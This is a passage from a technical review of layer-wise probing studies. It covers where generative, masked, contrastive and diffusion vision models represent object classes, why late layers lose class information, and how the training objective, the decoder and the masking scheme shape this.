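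But learning readable classes by predicting pixels takes a lot of computation. The 1.4-billion-parameter Image GPT reached 65.2% on ImageNet with 48×48 images, while SimCLR, a contrastive network with about a quarter as many parameters, reached 76.5% with images of ordinary size. OpenAI estimated that training Image GPT took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single graphics processor, compared with 70 for a contrastive network that performed similarly.

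### The same peak with other tokens

The middle peak might be peculiar to pixels, because they are such small units of an image. In *Vector-Quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2021) replaced pixels with learned codes. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, to describe each 8×8 patch of a 256×256 image by one of 8,192 codes. They then trained a transformer, called VIM, to predict the codes in order. Autoencoders of this type often learn partly from a comparison network trained on labels. Yu and colleagues left this network out for the probing experiments so that no label information could leak into the codes.

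Probe accuracy in VIM rose quickly over the first blocks, peaked near the middle and fell over the last few. The researchers used block 10 of 24 in the smaller version and block 15 of 36 in the larger one, about 42% of the way up in both. The larger version reached 73.2% on ImageNet, compared with 60.3% for an Image GPT of similar size and the same sequence length. Learned codes do not always bring such a gain. In the conference version of *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, a run on learned codes scored 65.3% at its best layer, against 65.2% for a run on pixels with the same sequence length.

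Tschannen, Eastwood and Mentzer (2023), in *GIVT*, removed the fixed vocabulary. Their autoencoder describes each 16×16 patch by 16 continuous numbers, and the transformer predicts a probability distribution over the next set of numbers. They fitted probes to each of the transformer's 24 layers with 25 labelled examples per class. Layers 10 to 20, a range that extends well past the middle, gave high accuracy on every dataset, and they chose layer 18 for the full ImageNet test. GIVT's autoencoder might do more of the image rendering, leaving less of it to the transformer's layers, although VIM also relies on an autoencoder and peaks earlier.

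Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, returned to pixel prediction with a more modern transformer and a different training set of 300 million photographs. In their smaller runs, the best layers were generally in the middle or somewhat later. Of the runs they probed layer by layer, the one with the most compute reached its highest accuracy, 39.75%, at layer 16 of 36.

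| Network | What each step predicts | Layers | Best layers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image GPT, 1.4 billion parameters | Colour of a pixel | 48 | Around the middle | 60.3% |
| VIM, smaller | Code for an 8×8 patch | 24 | 10 | 65.1% |
| VIM, larger | Code for an 8×8 patch | 36 | 15 | 73.2% |
| GIVT | 16 numbers for a 16×16 patch | 24 | 10 to 20 (18 chosen) | 65.1% |
| Largest layer-by-layer run of Yan and colleagues | Colour of a pixel | 36 | 16 | 39.75% |

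The accuracies are not comparable across rows, because the networks differ in size, image resolution and training data. The location of the peak is the more robust finding, since it holds across all of these differences and across kinds of token.

### Recognising and drawing scale differently

Yan and colleagues mainly studied how such networks improve with compute. They trained networks of different sizes with the same amount of compute, noted which size did best, and repeated this with more compute. They did this separately for three goals: a low prediction loss, accurate linear probes for ImageNet classes, and realistic completions of photographs whose bottom half was missing. For each goal, they fitted power laws relating the best number of parameters and the best amount of data to the compute $C$.

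| Goal (32×32 images) | Best model size grows as | Best amount of data grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | $C^{0.55}$ | $C^{0.45}$ |
| Classification | $C^{0.56}$ | $C^{0.44}$ |
| Completion | $C^{0.49}$ | $C^{0.51}$ |

According to the fits, ten times the compute requires about 2.8 times as much data for classification and 3.2 times as much for completion. The paper's claim that data must grow three to five times faster for generation is hard to reconcile with exponents this close. It is still plausible that generation needs somewhat faster data growth. Raising the resolution from 16×16 to 32×32 pixels helped both tasks, but a further increase to 64×64 barely improved classification at the larger budgets, while completions continued to get better. A small picture can show that something is a cat without showing its fur, so a network that must draw the fur has to learn a lot that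 is irrelevant to the class.

The researchers predict that next-pixel networks would exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet with about $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 to 5,000 times the compute they cite for established methods with comparable accuracy, and thousands of times the compute of their largest run. Their best measured accuracy was 46.41%.

### A comparison with three other networks

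The studies described so far probed only generative networks and relied on earlier work to show that probe accuracy in discriminative networks peaks in late layers. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) probed both kinds on the same images. They tested Image GPT; VGG-19, a classifier slightly deeper than VGG-16; CLIP, a contrastive network that matches images with captions; and DINOv2, which learns without labels, largely by matching different views of an image. For each network, they trained linear probes on one early, one middle and one late layer to sort photographs into 47 kinds of texture, such as "braided". Accuracy peaked at the middle layer in Image GPT and at the late layer in the other three.

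The result extends the contrast from objects to textures. It also suggests that the transformer design alone does not cause a middle peak, because CLIP and DINOv2 are transformers too. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the training objective, because the models differed in other ways. Image GPT had several times as many parameters as any other model and at least twice as many layers, and it is the only one in which each position receives information only from earlier positions. The training data also differed, since CLIP learned from captioned images on the web. The profile of each network is coarse because it covers only three layers.

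### Building a description, then turning it back into pixels

Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the network works in two phases. In the first, each position gathers information from the pixels before it and builds a description of the whole image. In the second, the network uses that description to predict the next pixel. Yu and colleagues describe VIM similarly, with the lower blocks as an encoder and the upper blocks as a decoder.

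Suppose the rows so far show a cat's head and back. The colour of a pixel further down depends on whether it falls on a leg, on the floor or in the gap between two legs, and the network can estimate the colour better if it represents the object as a cat in a certain posture. Once the vector at that position specifies the likely colours of a single pixel, the category is of no further use there. It is also of little use to later positions, because attention in each block draws on the output of the block below. Information near the top of the stack can therefore reach later positions only through the few blocks that remain, and information in the last block's output cannot reach them at all.

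OpenAI compares the pattern to a bottleneck autoencoder, a network designed with a narrow middle layer that forces it to compress its input. Image GPT has no narrow layer, so if it does form a compact description in its middle layers, it learned to do so because this helps prediction.

### Is the class information lost or only hidden?

The late layers might still contain the class in a nonlinear form, which a linear probe can miss. Averaging could also cause the falling scores. If each late vector mainly represents its own next pixel, averaging over 1,024 positions may obscure class information that the individual vectors still hold.

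The Image GPT results are a reason to be cautious about linear probes. Chen and colleagues also trained the same network to restore randomly hidden pixels instead of predicting the next one. A linear probe on this version's best layer scored 6 points lower on ImageNet. But after they fine-tuned all the weights for classification, it did slightly better than the next-pixel version (66.5% against 66.3%). So classes that are hard to identify with a linear probe may need only some further training to become usable. During fine-tuning, a classifier attached to the end of the next-pixel network also eventually outperformed one attached at its best layer. Neither result shows that the late layers already held the information, because fine-tuning changes those layers and may have created it.

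The texture study by De Paolis and colleagues offers more direct evidence. It also compared layers without a linear probe, by finding each image's nearest neighbour in one layer and checking how near that neighbour was in another. On photographs of objects, Image GPT's earliest and latest layers resembled each other more than either resembled the middle layers. One would expect this if the late layers return to describing pixels, but not if they only scramble information about the class. The difference disappeared with very simple black-and-white textures, which contain little to describe beyond the pixels. However, nearest neighbours depend on whatever varies most between images, so the late layers could retain some class information that this measure misses.

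One way to better separate the two explanations is to repeat the depth profile with small nonlinear probes that read individual positions instead of the average. If the decline vanished, the late layers still held the information in a form the original probes couldn't read. The new probes would have to stay small, because a powerful one could recognise the object from the pixels alone. Their scores at the early layers would show how much of the recognition comes from the probes themselves. Another experiment is to probe for the next pixel's colour as well as the class. If late layers translate a description into pixels, the colour should become easier to read as the class becomes harder to read.

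Steering would test what information the network uses. Adding a "cat" direction in the middle layers should change many of the pixels the network generates afterward, while adding it near the output should affect little beyond the next pixel. If the late layers instead still rely on a hidden form of the class, erasing it there should make the pixel predictions worse. Both explanations could be partly right, since each block adds to the vector it receives, and class information may remain there after the network stops using it.

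Some networks that fill in missing patches have a separate decoder, which researchers discard before probing. If translating into pixels causes the decline, moving that work into a decoder should shift the peak towards the end of the remaining layers.

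## The same image transformer trained by contrast and by filling in masked patches

Image GPT differs in many ways from the networks that researchers have compared it with, so its middle peak may not come from its objective. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) removed most of these differences by comparing two networks with the same architecture and training photographs, one trained contrastively and the other by masked prediction. A linear probe identifies object classes best from the last layer of the contrastive network, but from an earlier layer of the masked one. However, where the masked network's peak falls depends heavily on which layers produce the pixels, and results from larger networks have since complicated both findings.

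### One architecture and two tasks

Both networks use the ViT-B/16 architecture, a vision transformer with 12 blocks. It divides a photograph into a 14×14 grid of 196 patches, each 16×16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, or token. Each position can use information from every other, unlike in Image GPT. Both networks were trained on ImageNet without its labels.

MoCo v3, the contrastive method, uses the InfoNCE loss, which compares one vector per view of a photograph. SimMIM, the masked method, hides some of the patches and trains the network to restore their pixels, so its loss applies to individual patches. SimMIM adds only a very shallow prediction head, so the transformer itself does nearly all the work of producing pixels. Park and colleagues checked their attention results on DINO, which matches views without using mismatched pairs, and on BEiT and MAE, which restore hidden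 patches.

The comparison doesn't control for random seed or data augmentation. It mostly uses published weights, with one network per method. Contrastive training usually recolours and blurs images as well as cropping and flipping them, while SimMIM's augmentation only crops and flips them.

### Attention collapse

In each block, every position gathers information from all positions in proportion to its attention weights. Attention distance is the average distance in the picture between a position and the positions it gathers from, weighted by those same attention weights. In the later layers, this distance is much larger in MoCo than in SimMIM.

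A large distance could mean that each position gathers information from a different faraway place, or that all positions gather it from the same place. Park and colleagues separated these cases with a score based on mutual information. Suppose one picks a query position $q$ at random and then a key position $k$ with a probability equal to its attention weight. The score is

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

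where $I$ is the information that the key's position gives about the query's position, and $H$ is the entropy of each. If every position attended only to itself, the score would be 1. If all positions had identical weights, it would be 0.

MoCo's later layers score far lower than SimMIM's. In MoCo's later layers, two queries in different parts of a picture have almost the same attention map, which usually follows the outline of the main object. The researchers call this attention collapse. A few attention heads (which compute attention in parallel within a layer) in MoCo's third layer score close to 1, so the collapse doesn't affect the whole network.

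Collapse makes part of the network redundant. In MoCo's later layers, outputs are similar across heads and across positions. Going from a small transformer to one with more heads made SimMIM's representations more varied but hardly changed MoCo's.

One experiment restricted MoCo's attention to nearby positions while keeping the contrastive loss. As the permitted area shrank, linear-probe accuracy fell and accuracy after fine-tuning rose, which is the pattern of a masked network. The range of attention therefore seems to explain part of the difference between the two methods, independently of the training objective.

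### Telling images apart and telling places apart

Singular values measure how far a set of vectors spreads along each of its main directions. Park and colleagues computed them for the 196 tokens of a single image, and for a collection of images, with each image's tokens averaged into one vector. MoCo's layers barely increase the spread among the tokens of one image, and some reduce it, but they greatly increase the spread between images. SimMIM's layers mostly do the reverse. This fits the two losses, because to lower its loss MoCo has to distinguish whole images, while SimMIM has to distinguish the contents of neighboring patches.

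The researchers also applied a Fourier transform to the grid of tokens to separate gradual changes across the picture from rapid ones, which correspond to edges and fine texture. The rapid changes were much weaker in MoCo than in SimMIM. To see whether this affects recognition, they tested linear probes on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs whose textures have been replaced while the shapes remain. MoCo relied more on shape than either SimMIM or a transformer trained on labels. Adding fine-grained noise to photographs also lowered SimMIM's accuracy more than MoCo's. Both gaps narrowed after fine-tuning.

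Generative training evidently does not always produce texture bias, since other generative models have seemed to favour shape. MoCo's shape bias may also come partly from training on blurred views, which lack fine detail.

### Accuracy by layer

Linear probes on each layer were more accurate for SimMIM in the early layers and for MoCo in the later ones. MoCo's accuracy rose with depth up to the end of the network. SimMIM's fell over its last layers, and its best layer was less accurate than MoCo's best.

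Park and colleagues also tested which layers matter after fine-tuning by resetting a few blocks to random weights before fine-tuning each network on labels. Resetting early blocks harmed SimMIM more than MoCo, while resetting late blocks harmed SimMIM only a little. They ran this test only once and did not adapt the fine-tuning settings to each method.

SimMIM's last layers also reduce the spread among tokens and weaken the rapid changes that earlier layers strengthen. Park and colleagues suggest that these layers behave like a decoder, much as Chen and colleagues proposed for Image GPT.

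### A separate decoder

MAE, or masked autoencoder, offers a way to test that explanation. Its encoder receives only the visible patches. A separate, smaller transformer, the decoder, then adds placeholders for the hidden patches to the encoder's output and predicts their pixels. Researchers discard the decoder after training.

When Park and colleagues ran a trained MAE on complete images, the later layers of its encoder, except the last, did not weaken rapid changes the way SimMIM's do. Attention in those layers also depended less on the query's position than in SimMIM, while attention in the decoder depended on it more. Much of the change seen in SimMIM's late layers therefore happens in MAE's decoder, which also produces the pixels. However, Park and colleagues measured only attention and frequency here, and did not report whether MAE's accuracy by layer also stops declining.

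In *MIM-Refiner*, Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy at each block with a nearest-neighbour test, which labels an image according to the training images with the most similar representations. In MAE's encoder, accuracy peaked in the middle blocks and then fell, more steeply in larger models. They also estimated how much each block lowers the reconstruction loss. Early blocks improved both measures. Middle blocks raised accuracy sharply but hardly helped reconstruction, and late blocks helped reconstruction while accuracy dropped.

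Alkin and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the decoder. Once the encoder is large enough, the decoder cannot lower the loss further by itself, so training turns the last encoder blocks into extra decoder blocks. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the same explanation and tests it by changing the decoder. In an MAE encoder with 32 blocks, the best features for classifying images, estimating depth and outlining objects appeared as early as block 20. Deepening the decoder from 8 blocks to 32 raised the encoder's nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet from 35.3% to 55.8%. Widening the 32-block decoder as well gave poor results, perhaps because the decoder then did work that the encoder would otherwise have learned to do.

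Decoder size may not fully explain the decline. Alkin and colleagues found a similar one in CrossMAE, which can use a deeper decoder, and in data2vec 2.0, which predicts learned representations instead of pixels. The late blocks of a masked network seem to prepare whatever its loss compares, whether pixels or learned representations.

This makes "the middle layers" an unreliable description of where a generative network holds its concepts. Block 20 is 63% of the way through MAE's 32-block encoder, but the standard decoder adds 8 narrower blocks, so block 20 is halfway through the 40 blocks used in training. Image GPT's profile covers the entire network and SimMIM's covers nearly all of it, whereas MAE's usually stops where the decoder begins. Comparing peaks across such networks therefore requires counting the discarded layers too.

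The late decline also looks larger in some tests than in others. MAE's largest common version, with 32 blocks, scored 58.1% on ImageNet in the nearest-neighbour test but 78.2% with a linear probe. A good deal of class information therefore survives near the end of the encoder, though it no longer dominates the representation. (The probe could draw on the last four blocks, which favours it somewhat.)

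### Training with both losses

If contrastive training mainly shapes late layers and masked prediction mainly shapes early ones, a network might benefit from both. Park and colleagues combined them in the simplest way:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}$$

With suitable values of $\lambda$, the combined network outperformed both MoCo and SimMIM on ImageNet, with a linear probe and after fine-tuning. The researchers examined the version with $\lambda = 0.2$ layer by layer. Its early layers resembled SimMIM's, with strong rapid changes and attention that depended on the query's position. In its late layers, attention collapsed and rapid changes weakened, as in MoCo. This version also did best on two other tasks.

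| Weight of the contrastive loss | Accuracy at naming species (iNaturalist 2018) | Average IoU at outlining objects (ADE20K) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SimMIM) | 62.1% | 35.4% |
| 0.2 | 68.8% | 42.2% |
| 1 (MoCo) | 66.2% | 39.7% |

In the last column, MoCo beat SimMIM at outlining objects. This fits poorly with another of the paper's conclusions, that contrastive training is unsuited to tasks requiring a prediction at every position. However, masked methods did better at detecting objects in other results that the paper cites.

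Kim, Kim and Lee had earlier combined contrastive training with next-pixel prediction in *Hybrid Generative-Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021). They applied the contrastive loss to the middle of a transformer and the generative loss to its end, assuming that the first half would act as an encoder and the second as a decoder. They also trained the same design with each loss alone. The results below are for networks with 24 blocks and 76 million parameters, on ImageNet images shrunk to 32×32 pixels.

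| Training | Block used for the linear probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Next-pixel prediction | 12th | 41.6% |
| Next-pixel prediction | 24th | 31.8% |
| Contrastive | 24th | 38.6% |
| Both | 12th | 43.6% |

The combined network predicted pixels almost as well as the purely generative one, with a loss of 3.045 bits per pixel against 3.042. Adding the contrastive loss improved recognition and barely worsened pixel prediction, at least when each loss had its own set of layers. The contrastive network's advantage at the last block is better evidence that the objective has an effect than comparisons between Image GPT and unrelated encoders, because the architecture was the same. However, each ImageNet figure comes from one training run, and the augmentations differed.

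A network can also be trained with one loss and then the other. Alkin and colleagues took networks already trained to fill in masked patches, attached contrastive losses to the later blocks and continued training for a few epochs. Nearest-neighbour accuracy in the 32-block MAE rose from 58.1% to 82.3%, and accuracy now climbed steeply over the late blocks instead of declining. So a short period of contrastive training was enough to reorganize these blocks, probably because the earlier blocks already provided most of the necessary information.

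Mixed losses have since become common. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) describes an encoder that combines DINO's image-level loss with masked prediction of patches. It also notes that adding a masked loss made SigLIP 2, an image-text encoder, more accurate on tasks that require a prediction at each position in the image. Comparisons of pure contrastive training with pure masked prediction, like the one from 2023, therefore no longer cover many of the leading encoders.

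### A theory of the two attention patterns

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024) derive both attention patterns for a very simple transformer in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*. In their setup, an image consists of several areas. All patches in an area share one feature, whose strength varies from image to image, and the features of different areas are orthogonal. One area, called global, has many more patches than any of the others, called local. The map of areas differs between clusters of images, so a patch's position alone does not determine its area.

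The transformer has one layer with one attention head. Gradient descent trains only the matrix that determines the attention weights. This matrix starts at zero, so at first every position attends equally to all positions.

To fill in a hidden patch, the network needs the feature of that patch's area, which only visible patches from the same area can supply. The researchers prove that training directs nearly all of a hidden patch's attention to those patches, even when the area is small. If the global area is much larger than the local ones, the network first learns to ignore the global feature when processing a patch in a local area, and then to attend to that local area's feature.

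In contrastive training, two views of an image match if both yield the same distinctive feature, which can come from any area. The global area receives the most attention at the start because it has the most patches, so its feature also receives the largest updates. All positions therefore end up attending to the global area, which is enough to bring the loss close to its minimum.

The theory uses random masking both to hide patches and to create the contrastive views, so recolouring and blurring do not affect the result. This strengthens the case that the objective itself affects attention. But the contrastive model averages its output over all positions before computing the loss, so training does little to make different positions gather different information. This assumption is realistic, because real contrastive encoders also reduce an image to one vector, but some of the collapse may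 come from averaging rather than from contrast. The model also has only one layer, so it cannot explain why collapse occurs mainly in late layers.

Huang and colleagues also measured how much attention varied between positions in the last layer of four trained transformers. It varied more in MAE than in MoCo v3 and DINO, which were trained to match views, or in DeiT, which was trained on labels.

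### Restoring pixels or predicting representations

Since 2023, much of the debate has shifted to what a network should predict. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, hides part of an image as MAE does, but predicts the hidden part's representation instead of its pixels. A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the target. JEPA is generative in form because it fills in missing content, but it never has to reproduce the data. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) repeats the common view that predicting pixels or patch codes scales well but typically yields less abstract features. *DINOv3* (2025) likewise credits prediction in representation space with higher-level features.

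In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) work out when this should be true for linear networks. Their joint-embedding methods include contrastive ones and others such as DINO. They assume the data has a few relevant components and many irrelevant ones, such as variation in the background. The augmentation adds noise that imitates the irrelevant variation, at a relative strength $\alpha$. With enough data, a supervised network learns to ignore the irrelevant components whatever the augmentation, but whether joint-embedding and reconstruction networks do so depends on the augmentation.

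The simplest case is an augmentation that adds only this kind of noise. Let $s$ be the variance of the weakest relevant component and $\lambda$ the variance of the strongest irrelevant one. With unlimited data, their condition for a reconstructing network to discard everything irrelevant then reduces to

$$1 + \alpha^2 > \lambda / s$$

If $\lambda$ is smaller than $s$, a reconstruction network needs no augmentation, because it keeps the components with the most variance and those are the relevant ones. If $\lambda$ is 100 times $s$, $\alpha$ has to be about 10. For a joint-embedding network, any nonzero amount of this noise is enough, because its training favors components that stay the same between views over those that change. Reconstruction is therefore safer when irrelevant variation is weak and nobody knows which augmentation to use, and joint embedding is safer when irrelevant variation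 is strong.

Experiments with deep networks supported the second half of that advice. As corruptions such as noise and blur became more severe, MAE lost an average of 25.1% of its linear-probe accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, another joint-embedding method.

But changing which patches are hidden can reverse the ranking. In *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained a small vision transformer to predict either pixels or representations, using the same predictor and masks for both. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, averaged over two seeds.

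| Hidden patches | Predicting pixels | Predicting representations |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 55.1% | 40.8% |
| In strips one patch tall | 52.9% | 40.3% |
| In twelve small blocks | 59.2% | 49.1% |
| In four blocks | 59.8% | 64.3% |
| In two blocks | 59.1% | 65.3% |

When visible patches surround each hidden one, simple interpolation recovers much of what is missing. An encoder that predicts its own representations can then encode only what interpolation recovers, which also makes its future targets easy to predict. Pixel targets are fixed, so an encoder trained to predict them can't make them easier in this way. The gap between random and block masks shrank from 19 points to 1.5 when a frozen network supplied the targets, which supports this account. However, the two kinds of training used different optimiser settings, and the experiment was small, with about 127,000 training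 images.

Pixel prediction's reputation may therefore come partly from the masks researchers usually pair it with. Yang and colleagues raised MAE's nearest-neighbour accuracy by 19 points just by hiding patches in 2×2 groups instead of individually. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) warns against blaming reconstruction itself, because an autoencoder designed for prediction outperformed a JEPA, though only in a toy problem with linear dynamics.

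### Larger networks and more data

Yang and colleagues trained a model called Pixio on 2 billion web images, using a deeper decoder, larger masked blocks and additional tokens to summarize the whole image. They compared a 631-million-parameter version with an 841-million-parameter DINOv3 encoder. With both encoders frozen, Pixio estimated depth in indoor scenes more accurately (an error of 0.268 against 0.320) and outlined objects about equally well. DINOv3 was better at identifying ImageNet classes with a linear probe, but the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers fine-tuned the last block.

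The old division between telling images apart and telling places within an image apart therefore persists at this scale, but it is weaker. Training data may explain some of the remaining difference, since ImageNet photographs made up about 10% of DINOv3's training data and none were deliberately added to Pixio's. More data was not enough to fix the original MAE design, which reached only 37.9% in the nearest-neighbour test after training on the same 2 billion images, compared with 59.5% with the three changes.

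Later work has given less support to the finding that contrastive networks have their best features in the last layer. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 2 billion parameters to match images and videos with captions. Its output was excellent for classification and retrieval, which are close to the training task. But its best features for answering questions about images, detecting objects and estimating depth were in intermediate layers, and the best layer differed from task to task. These intermediate features rivalled those of leading encoders trained by captioning or by self-supervision without text. The researchers had to train the network further to bring these features to its output.

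A peak in the last layer thus seems specific to concepts that the contrastive loss rewards directly, such as the category of the main object, which Park and colleagues also probed for. However, Perception Encoder's training also includes masking a sixteenth of each batch and training the masked tokens to match their unmasked counterparts, which may have helped the network retain spatial detail.

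## Image diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images at every level, from slight grain to pure noise, whereas a masked network such as MAE learns to fill in images that all have about the same share of patches missing. To generate a picture, the diffusion model runs the same network many times as the noise falls, so a concept must be located by both layer and noise level. Probes identify object classes best around the middle of the network or somewhat later, and at low to moderate noise. Researchers have also moved objects and changed styles by editing activations, with side effects that depend on when they make the edit. However, most of the models they examined had also learned from captions, class labels or a contrastively trained encoder, which makes them less pure examples of generative training than Image GPT.

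### Depth and noise level

Generation starts from random noise. The network estimates the noise in its input, a sampling rule removes part of it, and this repeats, often about 50 times. Many of these models work on a compressed version of the image rather than on pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1, a widely used open text-to-image model, an autoencoder compresses a 512×512 photograph into a 64×64 grid with four numbers at each position. The diffusion network removes noise from such a grid, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the clean grid into a picture.

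Researchers usually probe such a network with a real photograph by adding noise at a chosen level, running the network once and recording one layer's activations. Repeating this for every layer and noise level gives a score for each combination of the two, rather than one score per layer.

Two architectures are common. The U-Net, which Stable Diffusion 1 uses, is a convolutional network with attention layers. Its first half shrinks the grid in stages, from 64×64 to 8×8, and its second half enlarges it again. The smallest grid is called the bottleneck. Skip connections carry activations from each shrinking stage directly to the enlarging stage of the same size, so information can bypass the bottleneck. The diffusion transformer, or DiT, cuts the grid into patches and passes them through a stack of identical blocks, 28 in a commonly studied version. Like Image GPT, it keeps the same width and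 positions throughout.

Luo, Dunlap and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Hyperfeatures*, tested how widely useful information is spread across layers and noise levels. The task was to find the same point, such as a cat's left ear, in two photographs. One layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at one noise level placed 58.8% of points within a tenth of the image's longer side from the correct position. A small network trained on labelled points reached 63.7% when it combined 12 layers at one noise level, and 72.6% when it combined the same layers at 11 noise levels. Some of the first gain came from the labelled training, since one well-chosen layer and noise level reached 64.0% after similar training. The second gain is better evidence that different noise levels hold complementary information. DINOv2 reached 68.3% from a single layer without labelled points, so its information about matching parts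 seems to be more concentrated in one layer, although it received much larger input images.

### Where object classes are readable

Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) compared four parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Revelio*. They gave the model lightly noised photographs with an empty prompt, averaged each layer's activations over all positions, and trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer. To measure whether the ten images that activated a feature most strongly belonged to the same class, they calculated the standard deviation of the images' class labels and averaged it over 1,000 features. A low average means that features tend to respond to one class.

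| Part of the U-Net | Cat and dog breeds | Caltech-101 objects | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| First upsampling block | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Second upsampling block | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.30 |
| Third upsampling block | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

On the pet photographs, bottleneck features grouped animals in similar positions, features of the second upsampling block grouped animals of the same breed, and features of the third responded to textures such as grass. On Caltech-101, whose classes include sailing ships and elephants, the bottleneck features were the purest. Kim and colleagues suggest that a coarse outline is enough to separate such classes, while breeds require detail that the network restores later. The purity score is crude because it treats class numbers as quantities, so a pair of images from classes 1 and 2 counts as purer than a pair from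 classes 1 and 30.

The researchers also trained a small convolutional classifier on each layer's activations. In this test, the second upsampling block was best for both coarse and fine classes. On pet breeds it reached 88.6%, compared with 70.0% for the bottleneck. The results of the two tests may differ because the classifier received the whole map of activations, while the sparse autoencoder received only an average over positions. A larger map can hold more detail than the bottleneck's, but averaging discards much of that extra detail.

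The second upsampling block is the seventh of the U-Net's nine stages, counting the four shrinking stages, the bottleneck and the four enlarging stages. Accuracy therefore peaks well past the middle of the network but some way before the output, and it falls sharply in the next block. Kim and colleagues attribute this fall to the later blocks reconstructing pixels, the same explanation other researchers gave for Image GPT and SimMIM. The autoencoder probably does not determine where the peak occurs, because DeepFloyd-IF, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, also did much better at the second upsampling block than at the bottleneck (84.1% against 61.2%).

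A diffusion transformer has no bottleneck, but its most class-specific features are also in the middle. Of the five blocks that Kim and colleagues tested with sparse autoencoders, block 14 of 28 had the purest features for pet breeds. A classifier on that block reached 88.6%, the same as the best block of Stable Diffusion. The activations of Stable Diffusion's U-Net also divided a picture into recognisable regions, and some of its features responded to a particular pose or composition. The researchers found neither pattern in the transformer. So the architecture affects how a diffusion model arranges spatial information, even when classes are about equally easy to read from its activations.

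In *Diff-Feat*, Lan, Zheng and Yin (2025) found a similar peak with linear probes. In a 28-block DiT, block 12 was best for identifying the objects in a photograph, at every noise level they tried and across several image collections. They also probed six models of another design, U-ViT, with 13, 21 or 29 layers. The best layer came later in deeper models, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between its position and the total number of layers.

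A rank correlation shows only that two orderings agree, not that the best layer stays at a fixed fraction of the model's depth. In the two smallest models, the best layers were the 9th and 10th of 13, or 69% and 77% of the way through. In the four larger models, they were 52% to 57% of the way through. The six models had only three different depths, and the two smallest were trained on different image datasets than the others, so training data could also explain the shift. The results support a peak in the middle or later, but not at a fixed fraction of the depth.

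Noise degrades probes for fine classes before probes for coarse ones. Lan and colleagues measured how much noise a probe tolerates before its score falls below 95% of its peak, on a scale from 0 for a clean image to 1,000 for pure noise. Probes for specific kinds of object fell below that threshold between levels 100 and 150, while probes for broad categories still met it at 200. Kim and colleagues found a matching pattern with sparse features, where breeds were clearest at level 25 and Caltech-101 objects at level 200. Large shapes remain detectable in very noisy images, so this ordering may depend more on what is still visible in the input than on anything specific to the network.

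A further complication is that the DiT Lan and colleagues probed was trained to generate ImageNet pictures of a requested class. They gave it an empty label when probing, but its weights had already adapted to labels. Although the network never had to predict a class, training with labels encouraged it to organise images by class, whereas Image GPT was trained without labels.

### How early the final image becomes readable

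Probes can also test when during generation the content of the finished picture becomes readable. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 15 steps and trained linear probes on the model's attention layers at each step. One probe marked the main object in the finished picture, and another estimated how far away each point in the scene appeared. Other networks labeled the finished images to provide the correct answers.

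By the fifth step, when the picture still looked extremely noisy, the main-object probe had nearly reached its final accuracy. Its Dice score, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.84 at that step and 0.85 at the last. The best score on an untrained copy of the network was 0.30. The error in estimated depth was 0.53 at the fifth step and 0.47 at the last, compared with 0.95 for the untrained copy. Stable Diffusion 1.4 received no depth information in training, so it must have learned about depth from flat pictures and their captions.

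Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, found traces of the layout even earlier. They trained separate sparse autoencoders at the start, middle and end of generation, and labelled each feature with the objects it tended to overlap, much as network dissection labels units. Using the bottleneck's features from the first of 50 steps, they could predict roughly where each object in the prompt would appear (average IoU 0.26). Predictions improved until about the middle of generation and then levelled off, partly because the reference masks were imperfect.

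Whether a generated face will smile can be predicted better than chance from the initial noise, before the network does anything. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, used a sampling rule that adds no randomness after the start, so the initial noise fully determines the picture. A probe trained on this noise alone predicted whether the face would be smiling with 60.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. As a control, they mixed fresh noise of the same strength into finished pictures, and a probe on these was right only 50.4% of the time. Accuracy rose gradually as generation went on.

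The effect varied greatly between images. The researchers ranked small generated images from ten classes by how confidently a classifier recognised them. Probes on the initial noise predicted the class with 47.0% accuracy for the most confident tenth of images and 18.1% for the least confident tenth, compared with 10% by chance. The comparison is partly circular, because the same classifier supplied the labels used to score the probes, and its labels are least reliable for ambiguous images. But when the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to chance, so the probes had not just memorised noise patterns.

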